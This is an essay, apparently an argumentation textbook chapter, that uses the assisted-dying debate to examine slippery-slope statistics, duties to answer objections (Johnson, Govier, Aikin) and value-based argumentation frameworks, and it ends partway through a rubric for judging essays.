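Canada recorded 16,499 medically assisted deaths in 2024, which was 5.1% of all deaths in the country. Opponents often cite the rise in these deaths as evidence of a slippery slope. Vachon (2026), in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, compares the 2024 figure, which she misdates to 2025, with 1,018 deaths in 2016 and says that governments "have chosen expansion over restraint". The 2016 figure covers only about half a year because the law took effect in June.

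A rise in numbers is also different from a change in the rules. The annual total rose by 11,038 between 2019 and 2024, and people whose death was not foreseeable account for only 732 of that, or about 7%. The rest came from people close to death, the group the original law was meant for. The 2021 amendments also relaxed some safeguards for this group, including a ten-day waiting period, so the legal changes may have contributed more than 7% of the rise.

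Canadian doctors still turned down some requests for help to die in 2024. Among people who were not close to death and either received help or were found ineligible, assessors turned down 321 of 1,053, or 30%. Among people close to death, they turned down under 4%. We can't tell from these figures whether the assessors turned down the right people.

In the Netherlands, 9,958 people died by euthanasia in 2024, nearly 6% of all deaths, up from 1.9% in 1999. Quell (2026), in *Euthanasia accounts for nearly 6% of Dutch deaths, report finds*, takes these figures from research commissioned by the health ministry and adds that only 45 of those people were under 30. According to NL Times' *Societal change behind increase in euthanasia; Doctors experience more pressure* (2026), the researchers attribute the rise mainly to changes in society and in how people see death. This is consistent with a slippery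 slope in which the law changed attitudes, but attitudes may have changed for other reasons and produced both the law and the rise. Doctors also report more pressure from patients and their loved ones. A daughter who presses a doctor may be conveying her father's wish or her own, and her pressure would support the objection about pressure on patients only if the wish is her own.

Belgium's euthanasia rate more than doubled in five years, to 4% of deaths in 2025, and 1,117 of the people who died by euthanasia that year were not expected to die soon. The Catholic Herald's *Belgium's euthanasia rate more than doubles in five years, report finds* (2026) presents these official figures as a warning. But the 1,117 cases do not show that legislators widened the Belgian law of 2002, because that law, like the Dutch one, never required patients to be dying. A better example of widening is the 2014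 amendment, which let some terminally ill children qualify.

By contrast, Oregon's assisted dying law, in force since 1997, limited eligibility to adults whom doctors expected to die within six months, and kept that limit for more than 25 years. Legislators did relax other rules, for instance by dropping the requirement to live in Oregon.

There is good evidence that use of these laws grows, at least for a time, and that legislators sometimes extend them to new groups, as Canada and Belgium did. Canada's extension followed a court ruling about rights, which fits a slope of precedent. A country whose courts cannot strike down legislation would lack that route. The evidence for loss of control is weaker, since Canada's Parliament scheduled an extension to mental illness, postponed it twice and is now considering whether to cancel it. None of these totals shows that doctors have ended the lives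 of people who did not want to die, which would take investigations of individual cases.

### Why the figures need a moral premise

If "widening" means that more people qualify, Canada's assisted dying law widened in 2021. But that is an objection only if the newly eligible people should not have qualified, which death statistics cannot establish.

Someone who opposed Britain's Reform Act of 1832 might have warned that giving the vote to more men of property would lead to votes for labourers, and eventually for women. The prediction came true, but hardly anyone now thinks it was a good reason to vote against the Act, because few people object to labourers or women voting.

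Opponents and supporters agree that 732 people in Canada received medical assistance in dying in 2024 although they were not close to death, but they disagree about whether this number shows harm. An opponent may think the law should have protected these people, while a supporter may think the original law would have left them to suffer for years. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, a post on their newsletter *MAiD in Canada*, object that an exclusion Parliament introduced as temporary is about to become indefinite. From their point of view, this is a slide in the wrong direction.

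Both sides would call it a harm if a doctor ended the life of a patient who had asked to live, so an opponent who could show that a law makes such cases more likely would have a strong argument. But the objection that the law will widen usually concerns people who do ask to die. The opponent therefore has to give a reason for refusing them that is acceptable without assuming that every extension is an abuse. A supporter who calls the fear of widening irrational should say which extension they would vote against. If they would welcome all of them, they agree with the opponent about where the law may lead and disagree only about whether that outcome would be bad.

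## The duty to answer objections

A supporter of assisted dying who speaks in parliament knows that others will object that the law could be widened and that frail patients could be pressured. Suppose the supporter gives only the two premises and the balancing principle. Ralph Johnson would have called this argument unfinished because it doesn't answer the expected objections.

In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Johnson called an argument's premises and conclusion its illative core ("illative" means "relating to inference"). He held that an argument also has a dialectical tier, in which the arguer addresses known objections and rival positions. According to McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a set of notes on the book, the arguer should also address the consequences of their position in this tier. Govier had already argued in *Arguing Forever?* (1997), responding to an earlier version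 of the theory, that this third task is unnecessary because anyone who thinks a position has bad consequences can raise them as an objection.

### Why premises and a conclusion may not be enough

Johnson based his case on the purpose of arguing, which he thought was mainly rational persuasion. People mostly argue about questions on which others disagree. A legislator who has heard that relatives press patients into asking for help will want to know how the supporter responds, and can reasonably withhold agreement until then. Johnson also described arguing as an exercise in "manifest rationality", meaning that an argument should both be rational and look rational to its audience. If a supporter ignores a well-known objection, the audience cannot tell whether the supporter has a good answer to it.

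Govier criticised the details of the proposal but liked its spirit, partly because of a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn. Kuhn interviewed 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about what causes unemployment, failure at school and the return of former prisoners to crime. When asked for a different view, one person replied, "I think they'll say the same thing I would say." Half of the people interviewed could not state an objection to their own view, and a duty to answer objections would at least make people look for some.

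Johnson held that arguers must look rational, and so must answer even criticisms they know to be misguided. Liang and Xie (2010), in *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?*, object that such replies do not improve the argument and may waste the arguer's effort. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, reports a similar complaint from Jonathan Adler, who thought that an arguer with good reason to believe an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why.

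Aikin defends Johnson by distinguishing whether an argument is good in itself from whether it gives a particular hearer reasons that the hearer can recognise as good. For example, a palliative specialist might tell a public meeting that treatment cannot relieve some patients' pain, and a man might object that morphine can relieve any pain if the dose is high enough. The specialist has often heard this objection and has treated patients for whom it was false. Her evidence is just as good if she ignores him. But her silence looks like dogmatism to him, and he cannot reasonably accept her conclusion while he believes his objection is sound.

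An arguer has to answer an objector if she wants to persuade him rationally. But an evaluator who knows that the objection fails should not think less of her evidence because she ignored it.

### Does every reply need a reply?

Govier noticed that a reply to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, then each reply needs one too, and so does each reply in that tier. An arguer who faced three objections to every argument would have to give 3 replies in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third, and the rounds would never end. Govier called this "a staircase that mounts forever", and thought it implausible that anyone should have to give infinitely many arguments for one conclusion.

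Johnson answers her in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*. He says he meant only that a paradigm case of an argument has a dialectical tier, and admits that his book was confusing about this. The revision stops the regress, because a reply need not be a paradigm case. It also weakens his original claim, since a speech that answers no objections can now be a complete, though less developed, argument.

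He also draws a parallel with premises, which is more convincing. One could demand an argument for every premise, then an argument for each premise of that argument, and so on, but everyone accepts that an arguer may stop at premises it is reasonable to grant. Replies to objections can stop in the same way. Suppose the supporter answers the objection about pressure by saying that a second doctor will see each patient alone. The supporter owes another reply only if somebody doubts that this will help, for example by pointing out that relatives can coach a patient beforehand. The number of replies depends on how many serious objections people have, and they usually run out of objections or time. *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) likewise argues that every assertion may need a defence when somebody challenges it, and that the resulting regress is not a problem.

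Govier's own proposal also limits which objections an arguer must answer. An arguer makes what she calls an Exhaustive Case by answering every objection and rival position that anyone has raised so far, and a Good Case by answering the significant ones. Both depend on the date, since an arguer could finish an Exhaustive Case on 30 November and meet a new objection on 1 December. She does not find this alarming, because few issues people argue about are ever settled for good.

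### Which objections need an answer

In *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, Johnson (1999) says that which objections to answer depends on whether the arguer is still constructing the argument or is revising it after others have responded.

An arguer can only anticipate objections while constructing an argument. Johnson accepts Hitchcock's suggestion that the arguer should deal with those the audience can reasonably expect to hear about. These include the standard objections, which people familiar with the issue already know, such as the three common objections to assisted dying. A legislator who opens the debate on a bill should answer all three, while somebody writing a short letter to a newspaper may have room for only one.

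An arguer may also know of a serious objection that nobody else has heard. Suppose the supporter has seen an unpublished hospital report suggesting that the interviews in the bill would miss most cases of pressure. Opponents cannot raise this objection, but on Johnson's view the supporter still has to answer it. Walton's distinction between persuasion and deliberation supports Johnson here. In a persuasion dialogue, each side presents only the information that helps its own case, but people deliberating together about what to do must be willing to share what they know. Legislators choosing a law for a whole country ought to be deliberating, even if they often behave as if they were only trying to win.

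Johnson thinks that once people have responded to an argument, the arguer should answer every serious objection unless there is a good reason not to. One answer is enough when several people raise the same point. An objection is serious if somebody has argued for it, it appears to show that the argument is wrong, and it concerns a premise that the argument depends on. Even this can be a lot of work. The philosopher John Searle wrote that if he answered all his critics "I would have time for nothing else".

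In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, Johnson (2001) makes the duty to answer a response proportional to how much damage it could do to the argument. He says the arguer should answer detailed critiques first, then criticisms of specific points, then objections without a supporting argument, and then rival positions. Favourable comments and requests for clarification come last.

This order can go wrong in a public debate. A woman with a degenerative illness might say only, "I would feel I had to ask." Because she has not given an argument, Johnson would rank her remark below a professor's ten-page critique of how the bill defines "competent". But her remark may point to a much worse problem with the law. It would then rank first under Johnson's own principle that the duty to answer depends on the possible damage.

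Govier adds that an arguer should answer an objection the audience takes seriously, even if the arguer finds it silly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires answers only to reasonable objections. The right standard seems to depend on the arguer's purpose, as it did with acceptable premises. Someone who wants one legislator's vote should answer that legislator's objections, including the bad ones, while someone who claims that the law would be justified should answer the strongest objections available, even if nobody in the audience has thought of them.

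Johnson later suggested that arguers could treat objections as opportunities and choose among them partly by their own interests, though he admitted he did not know how to combine interest with obligation. There is good reason for caution because, as he wrote in his 2001 paper, an arguer may have no interest in the criticism that matters most.

### When a reply is good enough

Johnson eventually proposed three tests for a dialectical tier. The arguer should state each objection accurately, reply to it adequately and choose the appropriate objections to answer. His example is John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a government assumes its own infallibility when it silences an opinion. He then gave the objection that governments act on fallible judgment in everything they do, and that banning a false opinion assumes no more infallibility than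 any other policy. Mill replied that it assumes much more. He thought it reasonable to rely on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it, but not to forbid people to make the attempt.

Johnson defines an adequate reply as one that is itself a cogent argument. He contrasts this with Searle's reply to Jonathan Cohen, who had published a detailed attack on a central concept in the theory of speech acts, which Searle defended. Searle answered in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted", and gave no reason.

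Aikin distinguishes two ways a reply can succeed. A restoring reply removes the objection, so the original reasons support the conclusion again. A re-establishing reply supports the conclusion with new information. Suppose a nurse says that a patient asked for help to die because his daughter pressured him. If the nurse confused him with another patient, pointing this out restores his request as evidence of what he wants. If his daughter did pressure him, but he had written down the same wish years before she knew he was ill, his note re-establishes the conclusion that the wish is his own. An evaluator then has to check the note, because the conclusion now depends on it.

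Judging replies this way raises the earlier disagreements about weight again. But people who disagree about whether a reply is sufficient can still agree that it misstates the objection or gives no evidence.

### Real and imagined opponents

Choosing which objections to answer is much easier when the opponent is present. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed the theory of pragma-dialectics in Amsterdam, treat argument as an exchange between parties who want to resolve a difference of opinion. They set rules for an ideal exchange, which they call a critical discussion. Under one rule, a party who advances a standpoint must defend it if the other party asks. They allow two exceptions. Nobody has to defend a standpoint again to the same person from the same starting points, or to defend it to somebody who refuses to be bound by any rules or starting points.

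Under these rules the opponent chooses the objections and raises them one at a time. Johnson (2007) observes in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* that the arguer then hardly needs to anticipate any. But the result depends on who takes part. Two healthy, wealthy legislators might follow every rule and agree to permit assisted dying without either thinking of patients who depend on their relatives for money and care. The rules also give less help to someone writing for readers who cannot reply.

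The German philosopher Harald Wohlrapp treats the opponent as a role that no real person fully fills. In *Replies to Commentators on The Concept of Argument*, Wohlrapp (2017) explains that a justification succeeds if it can settle any objection the opponent presents. The opponent represents an "open forum of arguments", an imagined discussion that includes the arguments people have produced so far and reopens whenever a new one arises. A thesis therefore stands only while no objection to it remains open. A real opponent's acceptance does not decide this, because people can be wrong about whether they have understood something. An objection can also improve a justification if the arguer can incorporate it.

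On this view the two legislators have not justified their conclusion, because other people have already raised the objection about dependent patients. But the standard is hard to meet on a moral question. Supporters have often answered the objection that helping a patient die betrays a doctor's role, but many thoughtful people believe it still stands. If that means the objection is still open, nobody has justified the claim that the law should permit assisted dying. The claim that the law should forbid it also faces an open objection, that a ban would leave some patients in pain that nothing can relieve. Wohlrapp's standard helps keep track of what each side has yet to answer, but legislators cannot wait until a conclusion meets it, because Parliament must have one law or the other.

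### Conceding and retracting

Govier says that when an objection is right, an arguer can amend the argument or the conclusion instead of defending the original version. A supporter who accepts that relatives pressure some patients can add a waiting period to the bill, or leave the bill unchanged and argue that its benefits outweigh the danger.

Arguers who concede something should make clear what they are conceding. According to van Laar, an arguer responds fully to an objection only by saying which parts of it they accept and which they aim to refute. "We take concerns about pressure very seriously" fails this test because it leaves open whether the speaker believes that relatives pressure patients, and whether such pressure would count against the law.

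Concessions also give the other side premises to argue from. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) describes several types of dialogue, including persuasion dialogue, in which a party wins by proving its thesis from premises the other party is committed to.

This works only if people can be held to their commitments and can also give them up. Suppose an opponent of assisted dying grants that competent patients may refuse a ventilator. When a supporter builds an analogy on this, the opponent withdraws the concession, then does the same with the next shared premise. Nobody could prove anything to this person, so discussion is pointless. It is equally pointless with an opponent who never retracts anything, because even a decisive argument will not change what they say.

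A reasonable opponent may withdraw the point about ventilators, but should do so openly and accept what follows. For example, the opponent would have to say what doctors should do when a competent patient wants the ventilator switched off.

### A duty of the argument or of the arguer?

Adler thought of answering objections as an imperfect duty, one that leaves people some freedom about when and how far to fulfil it. Because time is limited, he wanted inquirers to divide the work among themselves. On this view, the duty belongs to the person arguing, and an argument could be good even if that person had neglected it.

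Other theorists also begin with the arguer. Gascón (2015), in *Arguing as a Virtuous Arguer Would Argue*, holds that a good argument produced virtuously must meet the usual standards and come from someone in the right state of mind. *Missed Opportunities In Argument Evaluation* (2014) says that virtuous arguers are necessary for a good argument but do not guarantee one, and proposes assessing everyone who takes part. Requiring virtuous arguers is plausible if "argument" means the whole exchange, but much less so if it means a set of premises and a conclusion, since a dishonest lobbyist can offer excellent reasons.

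It is therefore better to judge the arguer and the case separately, as with the campaigner who shouted through a megaphone. If a campaigner refuses to discuss pressure on patients but a colleague has published a thorough answer, the case for the law is as strong as the colleague made it. Another campaigner might answer every objection patiently and honestly and still have a weak case, because the answers are wrong. (A third might include feeble objections just to get credit for answering them.)

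Johnson seems right that premises and a conclusion are often not enough to justify accepting a claim on a disputed question. What Blair calls global sufficiency also requires good answers to objections, but it does not matter who gives them or whether one person gives them all.

### Two replies about pressure on patients

A supporter of assisted dying might answer the objection about pressure like this:

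> Some people worry that vulnerable patients could be forced to die. But the law will contain strict safeguards, and nobody who does not want help will have to ask for it.

This reply is weak because it answers an easier objection than the one opponents raised. They worry less about force than about pressure and guilt, which can lead a patient to ask for help and appear to want it. The reply also mentions safeguards without naming any, so an evaluator cannot check them.

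Here is a better reply, which cites an invented study:

> Some patients will ask to die because relatives have pressed them, and no procedure will catch every case. The bill therefore requires a doctor who does not know the family to see the patient alone twice, two weeks apart, and to ask about money and care. In a neighbouring country that already does this, investigators re-examined 500 requests that doctors had approved and found pressure in five. I think the law is justified at that rate, but I would vote against it if they had found fifty. Other patients feel they are a burden although nobody has pressed them, and the investigators did not count these. I would amend the bill so that every patient is offered paid home care before a doctor can approve a request.

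The supporter now states the objection in a form that opponents would recognise. He or she accepts that the danger is real and counts against the law, and denies only that it is great enough to defeat the bill. The supporter gives evidence that an opponent can examine, admits what it leaves out, and changes the proposal to deal with some of those gaps. The supporter also commits to changing sides if the figures turn out to be much worse. The second reply is longer, but padding the first to the same length with more assurances would not improve it.

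An opponent can still object that relatives rarely admit to pressing a patient, so the investigators may have missed many cases. The supporter must answer this objection because the earlier reply depends on the figure of five. The opponent might instead accept the figure and say that five wrongful deaths are too many. The supporter can then explain why the relief of the other patients matters more, but may have no further evidence.

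Opponents have the same duty when supporters object that a ban leaves some patients in pain that nothing can relieve. "Palliative care is improving" is a weak reply because it ignores the patients whom the improvements will not reach. A better reply would estimate how many such patients there are, say what the law would offer them instead, and explain why protecting other people justifies refusing their requests.

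## Modelling disagreement about values

After several rounds of objections and replies, it can be hard to tell which arguments about assisted dying still stand, and whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about what matters more. Computer scientists who study argument have developed formal models that help with both problems.

### Which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored everything about an argument except which other arguments it attacks and which attack it. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" lists which of them attack which. A few definitions then pick out the sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together:

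- A set is conflict-free if no member attacks any member.
- A set defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

Dung gives the example of a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second replies that the first government does not recognise the second either. The first then calls the second government terrorist, which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. This remark attacks the reply and so defends the first speaker's first argument. The only preferred extension contains the first speaker's two remarks. Dung quotes the saying "The one who has the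 last word laughs best", but his definitions do not test whether the last remark is true, so whoever draws up a framework still has to judge each argument in the ordinary way.

Sometimes nobody has the last word. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions with one argument in each, and Dung's definitions give no reason to choose between them. The dispute about assisted dying can begin in the same way:

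- A: The law should permit doctors to help, because competent patients should be free to choose how they die.
- B: The law should not permit it, because relatives will press vulnerable patients into asking.

We could settle the question about Nixon by finding out what he believed about war, but no similar inquiry would tell us whether to accept A or B.

### Ranking the values

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), assigns each argument a value that it promotes or defends. For example, argument A promotes autonomy, and argument B promotes protection. The model defines an audience as a ranking of these values. An argument X defeats an argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and Y's value is not ranked above X's. An attack therefore fails if its target serves a higher-ranked value, and it always succeeds if both arguments serve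 the same value. After removing the failed attacks, the model applies Dung's definitions to the arguments and the remaining attacks.

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, meaning that it is in all the preferred extensions for every ranking. It is subjectively acceptable if it is in a preferred extension for at least one ranking. (Both terms describe whole arguments, unlike the criterion of acceptability, which is for premises.)

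Now suppose a supporter adds a third argument, and an opponent answers it with a fourth:

- C: Independent interviews detect pressure, so vulnerable patients will be safe. This attacks B.
- D: The interviews miss pressure from relatives, so these patients will not be safe. This attacks C.

Both C and D promote protection. The table shows which arguments each audience accepts as the debate grows.

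| Arguments so far | Autonomy ranked first | Protection ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B |
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | A, D | B, D |

At first, whether an audience accepts A depends only on how it ranks the values. Once C is added, it defeats B for both audiences, because B and C serve the same value and nothing attacks C. Both audiences then accept A, so a legislator who ranks protection first can support the law without changing that ranking. When D is added, it defeats C, B is reinstated, and the audiences divide again. "Objectively acceptable" is therefore a weaker description than it sounds, since it applied to A only until someone raised D.

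The example separates a factual dispute from a dispute about how to rank values. Legislators who disagree about C and D disagree about what the interviews detect, which investigators could check by re-examining approved requests. While the evidence is mixed, C and D attack each other. An audience that ranks autonomy first accepts A whether C or D is right, but one that ranks protection first accepts A if C is right and B if D is right. A study of the interviews could therefore change the vote of a legislator who ranks protection first, but not of one who ranks autonomy first. If the study supports D, only the dispute about ranking is left, and another study would not settle it.

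Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a special value that every audience ranks first, since rejecting a fact because one cares more about something else would be wishful thinking. Labelling C and D "fact" gives the same results as before. But if somebody labels C "autonomy", arguing that interviews protect free choice, C's attack on B fails for the audience that ranks protection first. This audience could accept that the interviews keep vulnerable patients safe and still oppose the law on the ground that those patients are in danger.

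Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, apply the method to a British debate about speed cameras. They first settle two factual questions, whether cameras would make motorists slow down and whether slower driving would reduce deaths. Assuming the answer to both is yes, they turn to how the government ranks its values. A government that puts its budget first, then life, then freedom from surveillance should install the cameras. If it moves freedom above life, it should do nothing, because the cameras intrude on privacy and the alternative, educating motorists, costs too much.

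### Taking somebody else's insulin

Bench-Capon's main ethical example comes from the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. He runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, finds her out, and uses some of hers. Coleman's version has three arguments:

- Necessity (life): Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their own lives.
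- Property (property): It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.
- Compensation (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

Compensation attacks Property, and Property attacks Necessity. Compensation defeats Property for both audiences, so both accept that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it.

Christie did not want to insist on payment, and so added the Poverty argument, which is based on the value of life. Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he could not pay, and if a poor man need not pay, neither need a rich one. Poverty attacks Compensation. An audience that ranks property first rejects the attack and still requires payment, while one that ranks life first no longer requires it. Both audiences still accept Necessity. In Dung's framework, which has no values, Poverty would defeat Compensation, leaving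 Property free to defeat Necessity. Adding an argument in Hal's favour would then lead to the absurd conclusion that he may not take the insulin.

The audience that ranks life first now accepts both Necessity and Property, although one attacks the other. This is consistent if Property means only that taking the insulin wrongs Carla in some way, rather than that Hal must not take it, because a pro tanto reason still counts when another outweighs it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument in this position "ineffective", meaning that people should acknowledge it but will not act on it.

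A critic might add that Hal is endangering Carla's life. This Danger argument shares a value with Necessity, so it defeats Necessity unless something defeats Danger first. Compensation attacks Danger, because Carla is safe if Hal replaces what he took, but the attack succeeds only if property ranks above life. Oddly, the audience that puts property first therefore lets Hal save his life, while the one that puts life first does not. If Carla has plenty of insulin, that fact defeats Danger for everyone, and both audiences accept Necessity again.

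### When each audience gets one answer

Attacks form a cycle when they lead from an argument back to itself, as when A attacks B and B attacks A. Bench-Capon proves that if every cycle contains at least two values, an audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty.

The proof first shows that every cycle breaks. Somewhere in each cycle, an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. When no cycles remain, one accepts every argument that nothing defeats, removes the arguments they defeat, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until none are left.

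The cycle between A and B contains two values, so either ranking breaks it, but no ranking can break the cycle between C and D, which contains only one. Bench-Capon allows single-value cycles for disputed facts but thinks that elsewhere they are a sure sign of flawed reasoning. That seems too strong, because people could reason well on both sides of a dispute about a single value, such as protection. An opponent might say that a ban protects patients from their relatives, and a supporter that a legal procedure would protect them better by bringing hidden cases before a doctor.

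For one audience, the procedure takes time proportional to the number of attacks. Checking every audience can take far longer, because *k* values have *k*! possible rankings, and ten values have 3,628,800. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, report Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. A ranking that makes the argument succeed can be checked quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Deciding objective acceptability is co-NP-complete, because a ranking that makes the argument fail can be checked quickly but is just as hard to find.

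Dunne conjectured that the problems would become easy if no more than two arguments shared a value. Kim and colleagues refuted this, but found a fast method for cases where the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks within either group. These results matter little for a debate between autonomy and protection, because one can check both rankings by hand.

### Does this explain why rational people keep disagreeing?

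In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon opens by asking why rational people disagree. One person may lack information, miss an inference or stubbornly refuse to accept a demonstrated conclusion. Bench-Capon thinks some disputes persist even when none of this is true, and value-based frameworks are meant to show how.

The idea draws partly on John Searle, who held that among perfectly rational and fully informed people "rational disagreement will still occur". Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this using what Searle called direction of fit. People's beliefs all have to fit the same world, but when people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their desires, and they may reasonably want different futures.

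The last row of the table supports part of this claim. Two legislators can agree on all four arguments, on which attacks which, and on what the interviews miss. They can also both reason without error and still vote differently. Persistent disagreement therefore does not prove that somebody is ignorant or illogical. This result is a formal version of Kock's view that reasonable people can keep disagreeing about what to do.

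But the rankings are inputs to the model, so it does not explain why the legislators rank the values differently or whether both rankings are reasonable. Someone who believes in moral truth can accept every theorem about value-based frameworks and still say that one legislator has the wrong ranking. The model therefore does not support Searle's view that both legislators may be right to want what they want.

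Two people can disagree deeply about how to rank values and still reach the same conclusion on a particular question. Suppose four arguments form a circle, each attacking the next, with two promoting one value and two promoting another. If the values alternate around the circle, audiences that rank them in opposite orders accept opposite pairs of arguments. If arguments with the same value are adjacent, both audiences accept the same pair.

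Differences in how people rank values cannot explain every disagreement either. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues examine when people's differing views could all come from one shared set of attacks combined with different preferences. Suppose one legislator thinks that A defeats B, a second thinks that B defeats A, and a third thinks that neither defeats the other. Different rankings of autonomy and protection can explain the first two views. But the third legislator would have to rank each value above the other, which is impossible, so they must disagree about something else, perhaps about whether the two arguments conflict at all.

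*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with Argentine students. In the first, 64 students judged a version of the insulin case. The value-based model predicted about 70% of their judgments about which arguments won. A simpler rule, that people accept arguments for the value they prefer, predicted 72%. In the second experiment, the model predicted 69% and the simpler rule 63%, so the comparison is inconclusive.

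In the fourth experiment, 74 students considered a criminal case in which one argument was that the police had obtained a piece of evidence illegally. No other argument attacked this one, so every audience should accept it, but 66% of the students who ranked evidence above legal procedure did not. Students seem mostly to have picked a single winning argument, so some may have accepted this one without choosing it. The researchers also found that when an attack failed, people tended to reject the attacking argument. The life-first audience, by contrast, accepts both Property and Necessity when the attack between them fails.

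These results count against the model as an explanation of how people actually disagree, though they do not refute it as an account of how people should reason. If people reject arguments merely because those arguments serve a value they rank lower, some of their disagreements will persist for worse reasons than a difference in ranking.

### What a ranking leaves out

Once D has defeated C, a legislator who ranks protection first must accept B whether relatives pressure one patient in ten thousand or one in three, though most people would want to know which. In *Audiences and Argument Strength*, Bench-Capon concedes that describing audiences by their values alone is "an over simplification". An action may promote a value strongly or weakly, and people differ in how they feel about risks and losses and in which authorities they trust. They also reorder their values from one occasion to the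 next.

One remedy is to replace the ranking with numbers. In a variant tested in the Argentine experiments, the strength of an argument X is

strength(X) = sum over all values *v* of (degree to which X promotes *v*) × (importance of *v*)

and an attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker. Suppose a legislator gives protection an importance of 9 and autonomy 6, and A promotes autonomy to degree 0.8, for a strength of 4.8. If pressure is rare, B might promote protection to degree 0.2, for a strength of 1.8, and the legislator accepts A. If pressure is common and the degree is 0.7, B has a strength of 6.3 and wins. The legislator's values are the same in both cases. This is closer to how people think, but the legislator now has to defend the numbers, which is the old difficulty of weighing reasons.

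The original model also gives each argument only one value, but A could promote both compassion and autonomy. In the first experiment, 31% of the students thought that the compensation argument promoted both life and property. A second variant allows each argument several values, and an attack then fails if its target promotes a value that the audience ranks above all the attacker's values. Arguers could exploit this by claiming that their arguments also promote the value the audience ranks highest.

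Dividing values too finely causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues point out that if every argument has its own value, then every argument is subjectively acceptable, and only unattacked arguments are objectively acceptable. An evaluator who separates "protection from relatives" from "protection from doctors" may therefore let some audiences ignore a factual reply that everyone previously had to accept. The choice of attacks also matters. Bench-Capon drew the insulin case as a line of attacks in one paper and as a circle in another.

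The most serious objection is that the model treats every ranking of values as equally reasonable. A nephew who ranks his inheritance above his aunt's life counts as an audience, so an argument he rejects is not objectively acceptable. To avoid such cases, Bench-Capon assumes that everyone regards the values in question as good, but the nephew might agree that life and money are both good and still put money first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that a framework can be limited to selected rankings. An evaluator could sensibly leave out the nephew's, but deciding which rankings to leave out is a moral judgment, and people who disagree about assisted dying may disagree about that too.

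### Arguing about the ranking

In Sanjay Modgil's extended frameworks, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, an argument can attack another attack, so people can argue about how values are ranked. For example, an opponent of assisted dying might attack A's attack on B by saying that protection should come first because nobody can reverse a wrongful death. A supporter can answer that nobody can undo a dying patient's month of agony either. Both sides must then give reasons for their rankings, as they would for any other claim, although they may still end with reasons that neither can defeat.

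In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek add values to a formal system that represents the premises and inferences inside each argument. This helps with moral arguments because an objection to a premise calls for a different reply than an objection to the conclusion.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) addresses how to reach a collective view when people rank values differently. With three or more values, a majority vote may not produce a ranking, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did in the imaginary 100-member parliament. Most members there preferred the broad law to the narrow one, the narrow law to no law, and no law to the broad one.

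Recent work on language models raises similar questions about values, mostly without these formal frameworks. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated everyday dilemmas. To decide which values to count, the researchers started with 267, kept those that at least four of five human and machine annotators called moral, and merged or dropped others until 48 remained. Forty-eight values can be ranked in more than 10⁶¹ ways, so nobody could test an argument against every ranking.

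Russo and Röttger (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched human judgments only when people largely agreed, and they appealed to a narrower set of values than people did. Conditioning the models' answers on profiles of the values people had used improved the match by 64.3%. Such a profile serves roughly as an audience, although it records how often people appeal to each value, not which value takes priority when values conflict.

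Giving a model a fixed moral outlook does not make its judgments sound. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded models for arguing well from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, with the models themselves as judges. The models became more consistent, but their moral judgments did not improve.

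## Writing a rubric and getting judges to agree

A teacher marking thirty essays on assisted dying, or a company testing thousands of answers from a language model, needs to apply the same standards each time. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge (a person or a model) uses to score a text. "Is this argument cogent?" is too broad to be a good criterion, because two judges can answer it differently and never find out where they disagree.

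Here is a possible rubric for an essay arguing that the law should permit doctors to help patients die.

| | The essay… | Can a judge score this without taking a side? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | states the moral premise that links suffering to permission | Yes |
| 2 | cites evidence that treatment cannot relieve some patients' suffering | Yes |
| 3 | describes the objection about pressure as opponents would | Yes |
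| 4 | supports its reply to that objection with evidence | Yes |
| 5 | makes no false claim about medicine or existing law | Yes |
| 6 | treats similar patients alike | Partly |
| 7 | relies on a moral premise that it is reasonable to grant | No |
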